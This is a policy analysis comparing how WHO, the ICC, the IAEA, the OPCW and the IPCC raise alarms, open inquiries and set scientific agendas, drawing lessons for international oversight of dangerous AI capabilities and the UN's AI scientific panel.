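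A declaration has two formal consequences. WHO may share with all governments information it previously had to keep confidential, and the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, for example on screening or travel. These recommendations are non-binding and lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them.

The affected government can argue and delay this procedure a little, but it has no veto. On paper, the international body can trigger the procedure itself, which is the kind of arrangement many supporters of an AI institution have in mind.

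### Four outbreaks

| Outbreak | WHO learned of it | WHO raised the alarm | Days between | Expert committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 11 February 2003, from China | 12 March 2003 | 29 | None existed |
| Ebola in West Africa | 23 March 2014, from Guinea | 8 August 2014 | 138 | Unanimously in favour |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019, from public reports in Wuhan | 30 January 2020 | 30 | Divided on 22 January, in favour on 30 January |
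| Mpox | 7 May 2022, from Britain | 23 July 2022 | 77 | Nine against, six in favour |

WHO acted fastest in 2003, when it had the least authority. The regulations then in force covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, but Gro Harlem Brundtland, the Director-General and a former prime minister of Norway, still issued a global alert about a new pneumonia. On 2 April WHO advised travellers to postpone non-essential trips to Hong Kong and the neighbouring province of Guangdong, and three weeks later it added Beijing, Shanxi province and Toronto. Canada protested, and WHO withdrew its advice on Toronto within a week.

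Travellers and airlines acted on the advice without waiting for their governments, although it was not binding. The outbreak was over by July, after some 8,000 cases and fewer than 800 deaths. The alarm was not the only reason it ended, because SARS patients were most infectious when they were visibly ill and hospitals could isolate them. The member states approved of what Brundtland had done. In May 2003 their plenary, the World Health Assembly, asked the Director-General to use unofficial reports and to alert the world when necessary, and the 2005 regulations turned this into a procedure.

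Eleven years later, WHO had the procedure but was slow to use it. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, called the Ebola outbreak in Guinea unprecedented in scale on 31 March 2014. WHO declared an emergency that May, but for polio. According to internal emails later obtained by reporters, officials discussed an Ebola declaration in early June and worried that it would anger the affected countries and hurt their economies. Almost a thousand people had died by the time Director-General Margaret Chan made the declaration, and more than 11,000 died in all. The delay looks worse because the declaration had an effect. Within six weeks, the Security Council had called the outbreak a threat to peace and the UN was setting up a special mission.

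According to WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020), the committee's members "expressed divergent views" on COVID-19 on 22 January 2020 and advised that the outbreak was not yet an emergency. China had 557 confirmed cases at the time. A week later the committee agreed that the outbreak met the criteria, and Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency the same day. The committee asked the world to see the declaration in a spirit of "support and appreciation for China", according to the statement that Rīga Stradiņš University reposted. WHO had a practical reason for such courtesy because it still needed China's data.

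The Independent Panel, led by two former heads of government, Helen Clark of New Zealand and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia, later reviewed the response. Tandon reported for the Tribune of India that the panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. The panel's *COVID-19* (2021) called the notification and declaration procedures "much too slow". The committee's hesitation delayed the declaration by eight days, but governments then wasted most of February on what the panel described as a "wait and see" approach. Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* quotes the panel asking why the declaration "did not spur more action". One reason may be that the committee had recommended no restrictions on travel or trade, so a government could note the declaration and carry on as before.

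Tedros declared mpox an emergency without the committee's support. At its first meeting, on 23 June 2022, the committee advised against a declaration, with eleven members opposed and three in favour. At the second, on 21 July, nine were opposed and six in favour, Tedros told reporters in a WHO (2022) press conference. He stressed that this was an informal count and that the committee had not reached a consensus, and said he had to act as a "tie-breaker". Most members had opposed a declaration, but the regulations gave him the final decision. It was the first time a Director-General had declared an emergency without a committee's recommendation.

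The members' reasons, which WHO (2022) published in the committee's report, are more instructive than the count. Supporters said that the outbreak met all three legal criteria. Opponents pointed to its low severity and its concentration among men who have sex with men, but they also feared that a declaration would increase stigma and create unnecessary demand for vaccines. Much of their case therefore concerned the effects of declaring an emergency, so the two sides were partly answering different questions. In *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency*, a Science report republished by EATG, Clare Wenham, a scholar of global health politics, objected that governments "need to trust that the process is the same each time".

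By October the committee agreed unanimously that the criteria were still met, according to PAHO's *Third meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) (IHR) Emergency Committee* (2022). Tedros ended the emergency in May 2023. It is hard to tell whether the declaration helped. The United States declared its own emergency twelve days after WHO's, but Spain had reported falling cases before WHO's declaration.

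### The amended regulations

After COVID-19, the member states amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025. Such amendments bind every party that does not object in time, so doing nothing, which usually preserves the status quo, means accepting the change. At first the new text applied to 182 of the 196 parties, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*.

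The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, saying they violated its sovereignty, as The Brussels Times' *USA rejects WHO amendments to combat pandemics* reported. Italy and Israel rejected them too. Four other countries had longer to decide, until March 2026, because they had rejected an earlier set of amendments.

The amendments' main addition to the alarm is a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies, or is at high risk of doing so. The Director-General also decides when to declare this level. Cyprus Mail's *WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics* (2021) reports that the Clark and Johnson Sirleaf panel wanted WHO to have the right to send investigators into a country swiftly and publish what they find. The amendments do not grant that right, and WHO can still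 only offer to help.

The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* states that the Director-General's recommendations remain non-binding under the amendments. Washington's objection shows that a government may see even a non-binding alarm as a threat to its sovereignty, and a similar objection to an AI alarm seems very likely.

### What made the alarms work

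WHO first learned of only one of the four outbreaks, COVID-19, from outside information. The affected governments reported the other three. Outside information is useful because it lets WHO question a government that has not volunteered answers, which makes it harder for that government to stay silent. But it does not make WHO act, since in the Ebola outbreak WHO declared an emergency more than four months after Médecins Sans Frontières gave its warning.

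The fixed procedure did less than its designers hoped. WHO had a committee and deadlines by the time of COVID-19, but it took about as long to raise the alarm as it had over SARS, before it had either. Four outbreaks of different diseases cannot prove much about speed, but they suggest that the Director-General's character matters at least as much as the rules. A procedure is still useful because it requires the affected state to answer, denies it a veto, and puts the experts' reasons on the record so that others can check an official's judgement.

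The consequences attached to an alarm seem to have mattered most. In 2003 WHO named places and told people not to go there. In January 2020 it declared an emergency in general terms, and most governments did not know what to do differently. But heavier consequences make officials more reluctant to raise an alarm. The economic harm that an Ebola declaration might cause was a reason to delay it, and fear of stigma nearly prevented the mpox declaration. Modest, automatic consequences, such as a meeting within days and the release of withheld information, may be the better compromise.

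### An alarm for AI capabilities

For the capability thresholds in the Call for Control, the equivalent of a case report would be a test result, such as one showing that a model can shut down a power grid unaided. This would establish that the model has the ability, but whether it amounts to an international emergency depends on other facts, which different people hold.

| What someone would have to measure | Who could do it | Main difficulty |
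|---|---|---|
| How often the model completes the dangerous task, with how much human help and at what cost | The developer, then an outside laboratory or the secretariat repeating the test | The result depends on the tools, time and instructions the testers give the model |
| What the same people could do without the model | Independent researchers running trials | Trials are slow, and some tasks are too dangerous to try |
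| Who can obtain the model, and whether its safeguards hold | The developer, national regulators and outside testers | Access can change overnight through a release or a theft |
| How many power grids, hospitals or other targets remain exposed | Governments and the operators themselves | Many countries have few specialists |

Even the first measurement is less simple than comparing a result with a threshold. Suppose a model fails a task in ten out of ten independent attempts. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 26%. The model could therefore still succeed one time in four. After a hundred failures out of a hundred, the limit is about 3%. Both figures assume that the testers got the model's best performance. A success is much stronger evidence than a failure, so a cautious body would set its threshold well below the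 level it fears.

If crossing a threshold raised the alarm automatically, the alarm would be quick and a reluctant official could not hold it back. But developers could keep their models just below the threshold, and every later model with the same ability would set off the alarm again. WHO's rules suggest an arrangement in between. A test result above the threshold would start a review with a deadline. The home government could nominate one expert and argue its case, but could not postpone the meeting. The experts would first assess whether the model had crossed the threshold and then, separately, whether an alarm would do more good than harm. Separating these questions would avoid much of the confusion that arose over mpox. The head of the secretariat would decide and publish reasons, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

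Two features of disease have no good counterpart in AI. First, other countries can detect an epidemic when infected travellers arrive, because their doctors can test those travellers without the first government's permission. A model that a company has not released leaves no such trace, so an alarm would depend on what the company or its testers chose to report, unless they had a legal duty to report it. Second, epidemics end, and WHO's recommendations expire after three months because the need for them usually passes. Once anyone can download a dangerous model, however, its abilities are permanently available. An alarm about it could end only when someone had measured the defences of hospitals, banks and power companies and found that they had improved.

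## The power to open an inquiry: prosecutors and inspectors

WHO can declare an emergency over a government's objections, but it can only offer to send investigators. Some other bodies can open an inquiry on their own initiative, but this doesn't guarantee access, because the government under investigation may control the documents, witnesses and buildings they need.

Three existing arrangements differ in who may open an inquiry. At the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences, the prosecutor can open one if judges approve. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can ask a government to accept a special inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, only a government can demand a challenge inspection of another government.

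### Three routes to an ICC investigation

Articles 13 to 15 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, provide three ways to start an investigation. A member state can refer a situation to the prosecutor. The UN Security Council can also refer one, even in a country that never joined the court. Finally, the prosecutor can act without a referral, using information from victims, charities, UN agencies or any other reliable source. In that case, the prosecutor must first persuade a panel of judges, the Pre-Trial Chamber, that there is a reasonable basis to proceed and that the case appears to fall within the court's jurisdiction.

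Many governments feared a prosecutor who would pursue political enemies, and the panel was the safeguard. Salinas Cerda's *Guarding the Gates* describes it as a counterbalance to the prosecutor's considerable discretion. The treaty also requires the prosecutor, after opening an investigation on their own initiative, to notify the governments that would normally handle such crimes. Each government has a month to reply that it is investigating the crimes itself. If it asks the prosecutor to defer to its investigation, the prosecutor must do so unless the judges decide otherwise.

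The UN Security Council can suspend an International Criminal Court investigation for 12 months at a time. An early draft of the court's treaty would have barred prosecutions in any situation the Council was dealing with unless the Council agreed, so a single veto could have blocked them. Under Singapore's proposal, which became Article 16, the court may proceed unless the Council adopts a resolution to stop it, and any permanent member can veto that resolution.

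When a state refers a situation, the prosecutor can open an investigation without the judges' approval. In February 2022, the prosecutor at the time, Karim Khan, announced that he would ask the judges for permission to investigate in Ukraine. Within days, 39 governments had referred the situation to him, so he no longer needed permission and opened the investigation on 2 March.

### Kenya and the Philippines

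Kenya was the first test of the own-motion power. Violence after the disputed election of December 2007 killed more than 1,100 people. A Kenyan commission recommended a special court, but parliament voted down the bill to create it, and Kofi Annan, who had mediated in the crisis, passed the commission's sealed list of suspects to the ICC. The prosecutor, Luis Moreno-Ocampo, did not need another government to accuse Kenya. He asked the judges for authorization in November 2009, and they granted it by two votes to one on 31 March 2010.

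The judges confirmed charges against four people, including the politicians Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto. In 2013, Kenyans elected Kenyatta president and Ruto deputy president, so two of the accused now led the government from which the prosecutor was seeking phone and bank records. Kenya asked the Security Council to suspend the cases, but the request got only seven of the nine votes it needed. Moreno-Ocampo's successor, Fatou Bensouda, withdrew the charges against Kenyatta in December 2014. She said that Kenya had withheld records and that key witnesses had died, changed their stories or refused to testify. The judges ended Ruto's trial in April 2016, and he is now president. Outside experts whom Bensouda appointed later criticized her office's work on the cases, so obstruction was not the only reason they collapsed.

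An own-motion inquiry can get further when a government that opposed it starts to cooperate. In 2021, ICC judges approved the prosecutor's request to investigate the Philippine "war on drugs". President Rodrigo Duterte had already withdrawn the country from the court, but the alleged crimes dated from its membership. His successor later fell out with the Duterte family, and in March 2025 the police arrested Duterte and put him on a plane to The Hague. His trial opened on 30 November 2026, and Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* calls it the biggest case in the court's history.

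### Afghanistan and the American sanctions

On 20 November 2017, Bensouda asked the judges for permission to investigate alleged crimes in Afghanistan, which her office had studied for about a decade. The request covered the Taliban, Afghan government forces, American soldiers and the CIA. The United States is not a member of the court, but Afghanistan is, and the court can prosecute anyone for crimes on a member's territory. The US secretary of state threatened to deny the investigators visas (South China Morning Post, *US applauds UN court decision not to probe Afghan war crime claims*). The judges refused the request on 12 April 2019.

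The judges accepted that there was a factual basis for an investigation but refused to authorize it because they expected so little cooperation that it would not serve "the interests of justice". On 5 March 2020, the appeals judges authorized the investigation, ruling that the earlier panel should have considered only the facts and the jurisdiction. The Afghan government then asked the court to leave the cases to its own prosecutors, which suspended the work again. The judges allowed it to resume on 31 October 2022, almost five years after the prosecutor's request, according to the procedural history in the International Criminal Court's *Warrant of arrest for Neda Mohammad Nadim* (2026).

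The United States had imposed sanctions on Bensouda in September 2020 and lifted them in April 2021 under the next administration. In September 2021 her successor, Khan, said he would concentrate on the Taliban and the local branch of Islamic State and give lower priority to alleged crimes by American and Afghan government forces. He cited the scale of the current atrocities and his limited resources. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) reports that victims and campaigners saw a double standard. Whatever his motives, his decision shows that someone with the power to start an inquiry can also leave part of it undone. Under Article 53 of the International Criminal Court's *Rome Statute*, a government or the Security Council can ask judges to review a refusal to investigate a situation that it referred, but victims have no such right.

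The United States reimposed the sanctions in February 2025, three months after the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. By August 2026 they covered nine of the 18 judges and both deputy prosecutors (Associated Press, *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court's president*, 2026). One of those judges, Kimberly Prost of Canada, had lost the use of her credit cards. On 9 October, the United States extended the sanctions to the whole court. From 7 April 2027, they will penalize companies and individuals that provide the court with services (van den Berg, *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*, 2026).

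Washington has also pressed the court's members to leave. Chad announced its withdrawal days after an American official asked it to reconsider its membership, according to *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (Quell, 2026). In the year to early December, seven countries announced that they would leave.

The judges themselves closed the American part of the Afghan investigation on 12 November 2026. They had earlier ordered the prosecutors to treat Taliban crimes since 2021 as a separate situation, which continues. They closed the rest because the prosecutors had not shown that they could investigate it effectively, according to Reuters' *Judges close part of ICC Afghanistan investigations* (2026). *Pre-Trial Chamber II of the ICC Closes (or Attempts to Close?)* (2026), a legal critique from EJIL: Talk!, points out that the court regulation the judges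 used applies only after the prosecutor has reported that no further work is planned. The prosecutors say they gave no such notice, and they have appealed. The acting prosecutor, Mame Mandiaye Niang, told reporters that judges should not be the ones to close a situation, according to ABC Color's *Cierre parcial de la investigación en Afganistán vulnera independencia* (2026).

The American strand had been dormant since 2021, so the judges gave up little that the prosecutors were pursuing. The timing of the closure may suggest a concession to Washington, but it isn't proof of one.

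The sanctions are weaker evidence against letting a body open inquiries on its own initiative than they first appear. The Palestinian government had in 2018 referred the situation that led to the Israeli warrants, so Washington was punishing an inquiry requested by a government as well as one the court opened itself. Washington's main demand is that the court try only nationals of member states, whoever starts the case. China and Russia have related objections. Human Rights Watch reported that after a summit of the three countries, their leaders declared that the ICC and similar bodies should not "abuse their jurisdiction". An AI body that acted only on referrals would still face this dispute the first time a government referred an American or Chinese company.

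### North Korea and the special inspection

IAEA inspectors spend most of their time at sites that governments have declared. The agency's standard agreement with states without nuclear weapons also provides for special inspections, which the agency can seek when it considers a state's information inadequate. In 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The agency's Board of Governors confirmed in February 1992 that special inspections could cover undeclared places. An "IAEA for AI" is a frequent proposal in the literature that Hatz (2025) reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, and its supporters often have powers of this kind in mind.

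The agency soon needed it. In May 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb, in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples from the equipment and used radioactive decay to date the work. Plutonium-241 slowly decays into americium, which the separation process removes, so the amount of americium that has built up since shows how long ago the separation took place. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14 years, so roughly 5% of it has decayed after one year, 9% after two and 14% after three. The samples pointed to separations in several different years, so North Korea had probably produced more plutonium than it had declared.

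On its own, the agency could show that the declaration was wrong, but not where any missing material might be. The United States supplied satellite photographs of two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that looked like waste stores and that someone had apparently tried to hide. Waste from those stores could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made. North Korea said the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme.

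Hans Blix, the agency's Director General, formally requested a special inspection of both sites on 9 February 1993. North Korea refused. Later that month, Blix's staff showed the Board the photographs in closed session, and on 25 February the Board called on North Korea to grant access within a month. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had accepted inspections. On 1 April, 51 days after Blix's request, the Board found North Korea in breach and referred the matter to the Security Council. The Council asked North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty.

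After that, the United States negotiated directly with North Korea. In an October 1994 deal, North Korea froze its plutonium production, and the two countries postponed the inspection until construction of two new power reactors was well advanced. The deal broke down in 2002, before construction had got that far, and the inspectors never got into the two sites. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

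Blix could ask for access without any government's permission, but he needed the Board to turn a refusal into an international dispute. The Board also chooses the Director General by a two-thirds majority. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) explains that the agency cannot punish a state itself and can only pass information to its members and the Security Council. Blix's request still made the refusal public and brought it before the Council within two months, but the outcome depended on what the major powers were willing to do.

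The agency's only other special inspection was in Romania in 1992, where a new government invited inspectors to examine its predecessor's activities. After Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, Syria allowed one visit to the site and refused further visits. Several governments thought the agency should request a special inspection, but it never did. The Board still found Syria in breach in 2011.

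Governments instead made it easier to ask for access. Under the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that the Board approved in 1997, a state must declare much more, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors may take environmental samples, and may visit many more places at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. These visits are an ordinary part of inspection, so asking for one does not imply that the state has done anything wrong. The protocol is voluntary, and more than 140 states have brought it into force, but North Korea and Syria have not.

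### Challenge inspections that no one requests

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention wanted an inspection that the accused state could not refuse. Under the convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member state can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member state. The requesting government must supply the information behind its suspicion. The Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, checks that the request is in order, notifies the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive, and sends the team. The state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but it must allow enough access to settle the question.

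The inspection goes ahead unless the OPCW's Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours. Stopping it requires three-quarters of all 41 members, or 31 votes, and those members must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. If both sit on the Council, the other 39 members decide, and the inspection proceeds if nine of them abstain. On paper, this is a much stronger tool than the IAEA's special inspection, for which the Board had to gather support after a refusal.

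The convention took effect in April 1997, and no government is known to have requested a challenge inspection. In the early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention but never requested such an inspection. Greengarden (2020) still called the procedure "uncharted territory" in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

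Governments may have avoided requesting challenge inspections partly because they would have to reveal some of what their spies know, which might expose how they know it. An inspection that found nothing would help the accused state, even if it had only moved the evidence. The Council reviews every challenge inspection for abuse and can consider making the accuser pay. The accused government could also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser's own chemical plants or military bases. After three decades without a request, the first one would look like a grave escalation.

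A more favourable explanation is that the threat of inspection deters violations. It probably deters some, but it did not deter Syria, which used chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013.

Governments can also take the less confrontational step of asking another member for an explanation, which it must provide within ten days. In 2021, 45 governments used this procedure to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW's Director-General can also start inquiries into serious allegations of chemical weapons use (International Peace Institute, 2017), and in 2014 set up a fact-finding mission for Syria with the Syrian government's agreement. The mission examined dozens of alleged attacks, including the one at Douma in April 2018, which killed about 43 people. Its inspectors reached the site two weeks later.

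At first the mission could establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. In June 2018, the member states voted by 82 to 24 to let the OPCW's staff identify those responsible. In 2020, the resulting team blamed Syrian government forces for several attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The members suspended Syria's voting rights the following year. The inquiry went further than any challenge inspection, but only because a majority of governments had widened its mandate. Governments also control who runs such inquiries, and in 2002 they removed the OPCW's first head.

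### Are body-triggered inquiries used more?

| Procedure | Who starts it | Who can stop it | Who supplies the first information | What happens if a state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICC own-motion investigation | The prosecutor, with judges' approval | The judges, or the Security Council for a year at a time; a state can take over cases it genuinely investigates | Victims, charities, UN bodies, governments | The judges can report the state to the court's members |
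| IAEA special inspection | The agency | The inspected state, in practice, by refusing access | The agency's own measurements and governments' intelligence | The Board can find a breach and refer it to the Security Council |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | A member state | Three-quarters of the Executive Council, within 12 hours | The requesting state | The Council can recommend measures and take grave cases to the UN |
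| OPCW fact-finding mission | The Director-General | The affected state, in practice, by withholding access | Governments, witnesses, public reports | The inspectors work with evidence from elsewhere |

Supporters of own initiative often argue that a right only governments can use will go unused, because governments dislike accusing each other. The chemical weapons agency offers the fairest comparison, since its two procedures share the same members, staff and treaty. Governments have never requested a challenge inspection, while the agency has examined dozens of alleged attacks. The comparison is still imperfect, because Syria had agreed to the fact-finding mission, and investigating an attack widely seen on video is easier than searching for a hidden stockpile.

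Of the ICC's first 17 investigations, seven began on the prosecutor's own motion, eight followed referrals by states and two followed referrals by the Security Council. In six of the eight state referrals, a government referred events on its own territory, often hoping that the court would pursue its opponents. Governments led the court to investigate in another country only in the cases of Venezuela and Ukraine, and Ukraine had already accepted the court's jurisdiction. The prosecutor has therefore clearly initiated inquiries without the consent of the government concerned more often than member states have.

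The IAEA's record contradicts the simple version of the claim. The agency can seek a special inspection on its own initiative, yet it has done so against an unwilling government only once. Officials, like governments, avoid a procedure that amounts to an accusation, especially if they expect a refusal and doubt that the Board will support them. How accusatory a procedure is may therefore matter as much as who can start it.

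These counts omit the occasions when an inquiry would have been justified but nobody opened one, so they cannot give a rate of use. They also cannot measure deterrence, because a government that abandons a secret programme for fear of inspectors will not announce it. The arrangements differ in too many ways for three cases to isolate the effect of the trigger. For example, a court that charges individuals threatens a president more directly than an inspector who counts fuel rods. Governments may also have let bodies open inquiries on their own initiative mainly where they expected little trouble from it.

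For an AI body, the Additional Protocol is probably a better model than special or challenge inspections. If inspectors could ask for a developer's safety tests only after alleging a breach, they would probably ask very rarely. They would learn more from routine visits to every large developer, with a right to follow up at short notice when two sets of results disagree. The body could then reserve formal inquiries for a refusal or a discrepancy that no one could explain. An inquiry could go ahead unless a large majority of governments voted within a few days to stop it.

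## The power to choose what is studied: climate scientists and the UN's AI panel

A scientific panel works mostly from published research, whereas prosecutors and inspectors look for facts that someone may be hiding. Setting the panel's agenda therefore means choosing which questions it answers, how prominently and by when. These choices can affect policy as much as the answers do. If a report on AI has a long chapter on jobs and one paragraph on losing control of AI systems, ministers will mostly discuss jobs, even if both parts are accurate.

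Governments approve the questions that scientists answer at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Scientists on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel) approve the questions they answer themselves, within limits that governments set in 2025.

### How governments and scientists share the IPCC's work

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. Its members are nearly 200 governments, which meet in plenary and decide by consensus. The scientists who write its reports assess published research and do no new research for the panel.

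A report starts with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline of the chapters and their topics. The plenary debates the outline, changes it if necessary and approves it. Governments and observer organizations then nominate authors, and the IPCC's Bureau, a group of scientists whom the governments elect, chooses among them. Other experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. The authors must respond to every comment, but they decide what goes into the chapters.

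Governments have much more control over the Summary for Policymakers, the thirty or so pages that most ministers and journalists read. Delegates go through it line by line and must reach consensus on every sentence. The session is scheduled for about a week but often overruns. The authors attend and can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters, which makes it hard for governments to insert a false statement, though they can still remove a true one. Governments then accept the chapters as a whole, without editing them.

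Governments therefore hold all the agenda-setting power at the IPCC. They choose the subjects when they approve the outline, and the timing when they agree on a schedule. They also control how the summary presents the findings to decision-makers.

### What this control costs and buys

In April 2014, delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary of a report on limiting emissions. The draft included figures showing the emissions of four groups of countries, sorted by income. Emissions from upper-middle-income countries, including China, had grown fastest and by 2010 almost equalled those from high-income countries. Several governments, mainly of developing countries, objected to the figures. Including them required consensus, so they were dropped from the summary.

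The objectors had in mind the climate agreement that governments hoped to reach in Paris the following year. The 1992 climate treaty gives the heaviest duties to a fixed list of developed countries. If every government approved a text that grouped countries differently, rich countries could use it to argue for a new list. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, later complained that delegates had also cut most of the summary's section on that subject to protect their negotiating positions.

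The authors kept the income-group figures in the underlying report, which is public but read by far fewer people. The objectors also had a reasonable case. A chart of current emissions by income group draws attention to China, while a chart of emissions since 1850, or of emissions per person, draws attention to Europe and North America. All three can be accurate, and choosing among them is partly a political decision. Berlin therefore suggests that governments will remove accurate information from a summary if it might hurt them in a negotiation, but it is weak evidence that they suppress science.

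More recently, governments have argued about when the IPCC should finish its seventh assessment. They review progress under the Paris Agreement every five years, and most wanted the main parts of the assessment ready for the next review in 2028. China, India, Saudi Arabia and some others preferred a later schedule, arguing that a rushed one would leave researchers and officials in developing countries too little time to contribute. This concern may be sincere, but a delay would also suit any government that would rather go through the 2028 review without new findings. Meetings in Sofia, Hangzhou and Lima in 2024 and 2025 all ended without an agreed timetable. Governments did approve the outlines in Hangzhou, so authors began work in December 2025 even though their deadlines were not settled.

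In return, a government that has approved every line of a summary can't easily dismiss it as propaganda, and negotiators can cite it as common ground. Governments also request reports on subjects that scientists might not have chosen. In Paris in 2015, they invited the IPCC to report on global warming of 1.5°C, which few studies had then examined. The report, published in October 2018, influenced the net-zero targets that many governments later adopted.

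Giving governments control over what a scientific body publishes may make them more willing to take part, but it doesn't guarantee that they will support its reports or stay. Two months after governments approved the summary of the IPCC's 1.5°C report, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the report. In January 2026, the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the IPCC.

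The procedure is also slow. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that an IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years, and that approving the summaries has become harder as climate politics has grown more bitter. He adds that the long cycles give reviewers time to check the drafts thoroughly. Such a cycle would be far too slow for AI. If one had begun when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, its report would be due in late 2028 at the earliest.

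### From the first draft to Resolution 79/325

A UN advisory body proposed a scientific panel on AI in 2024. That September, governments agreed in principle to create one, along with an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. From January to August 2025, they negotiated what the panel and the Dialogue would be allowed to do. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks and published a series of drafts.

The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarized the first consultations, was the earliest text and the most ambitious. It gave the Panel three tasks beyond regular assessments: to scan for future developments, offer early warnings about fast-moving technologies, and "initiate targeted research" on gaps in countries' capacity to use AI. The research task was narrow, but it would have let the Panel start research where none existed. The Global Dialogue could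 suggest subjects to the Panel but not impose them.

The first full draft, on 19 March, split the Panel into two committees. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, the Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20, and the General Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40. The draft gave the smaller, more scientific Expert Committee nearly all the power over what the Panel studied. The experts would define the research areas, set up working groups, appoint their chairs and oversee everything the Panel published, while the advisers would contribute.

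In May, a revised draft merged the two committees into a single panel of 40 and added an intergovernmental body. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes this body as a "Plenary on AI" under the General Assembly that would meet twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and provide input to it. The Plenary would also elect half of the committee that appointed the Panel's members. It would have had far less power than the IPCC's plenary because it could not vote on outlines or text, but governments could have used its meetings to tell the scientists regularly what governments wanted.

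The Plenary on AI was gone three weeks later. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* notes that the June draft had fewer details about both bodies than earlier versions.

| Text | Who would choose the Panel's subjects | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February 2025 | The Panel, with suggestions from the Global Dialogue | Horizon scanning, early warnings, some new research |
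| Zero draft, 19 March | The 20-member Expert Committee | A second committee of 40 advises; the three extra tasks disappear |
| First revision, 15 May | The Panel, with input from governments twice a year | The Panel may use only existing research |
| Second revision, 4 June | The Panel | The governments' plenary disappears; reports must be non-prescriptive |
| Third revision, 24 June | The Panel | An explicit limit to civilian AI; up to two updates a year to the Assembly |
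| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | The Panel | All three limits remain |

According to Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, the text changed because developing and rich countries could not agree on detailed operating principles. Developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could give the Panel administrative and governance guidance, and more say in nominating its members. Rich countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. The two sides settled for a vague resolution that left the Panel to write its own rules of procedure. The drafts fit his account, but he was a party to the dispute and the other side might describe it differently.

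Nearly everyone agreed that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies, though four of its 40 members have their main jobs at such companies.

The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), by consensus. The Panel's members serve three-year terms. The Panel must produce one summary report a year and may add thematic briefs "as it deems necessary". It can therefore start a brief on its own initiative. No government has to request the brief, approve its subject or read it before publication.

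The resolution's three limits restrict what the Panel can do with this freedom. Since it may only synthesize and analyse existing research, it can't commission an experiment or test a model, and it has no right to ask a company for data. If nobody has studied a subject, the Panel can only point out the gap. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, told the Assembly in June 2026 that studies of AI's effects take months or years, while companies deploy the technology without waiting for them. If the Panel could order even a few studies, it could reduce some of that delay.

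Because the Panel must be non-prescriptive, it can report that safeguards are failing but can't tell governments to require better ones. The IPCC works under much the same rule. The limit to civilian AI may be more awkward, because the same model can help a hospital defend its network and an army attack one. The Panel can study whether a model can shut down a power grid, but would have to leave out what armed forces might do with the model.

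The Assembly left early warnings out of the resolution, but the UN still calls the Panel an "early-warning system" in its *FAQ*. The Panel can publish a warning, but unlike the head of WHO, it has no power to declare a formal alarm, oblige a government to answer its questions, or call a meeting.

### What the Panel chose to study

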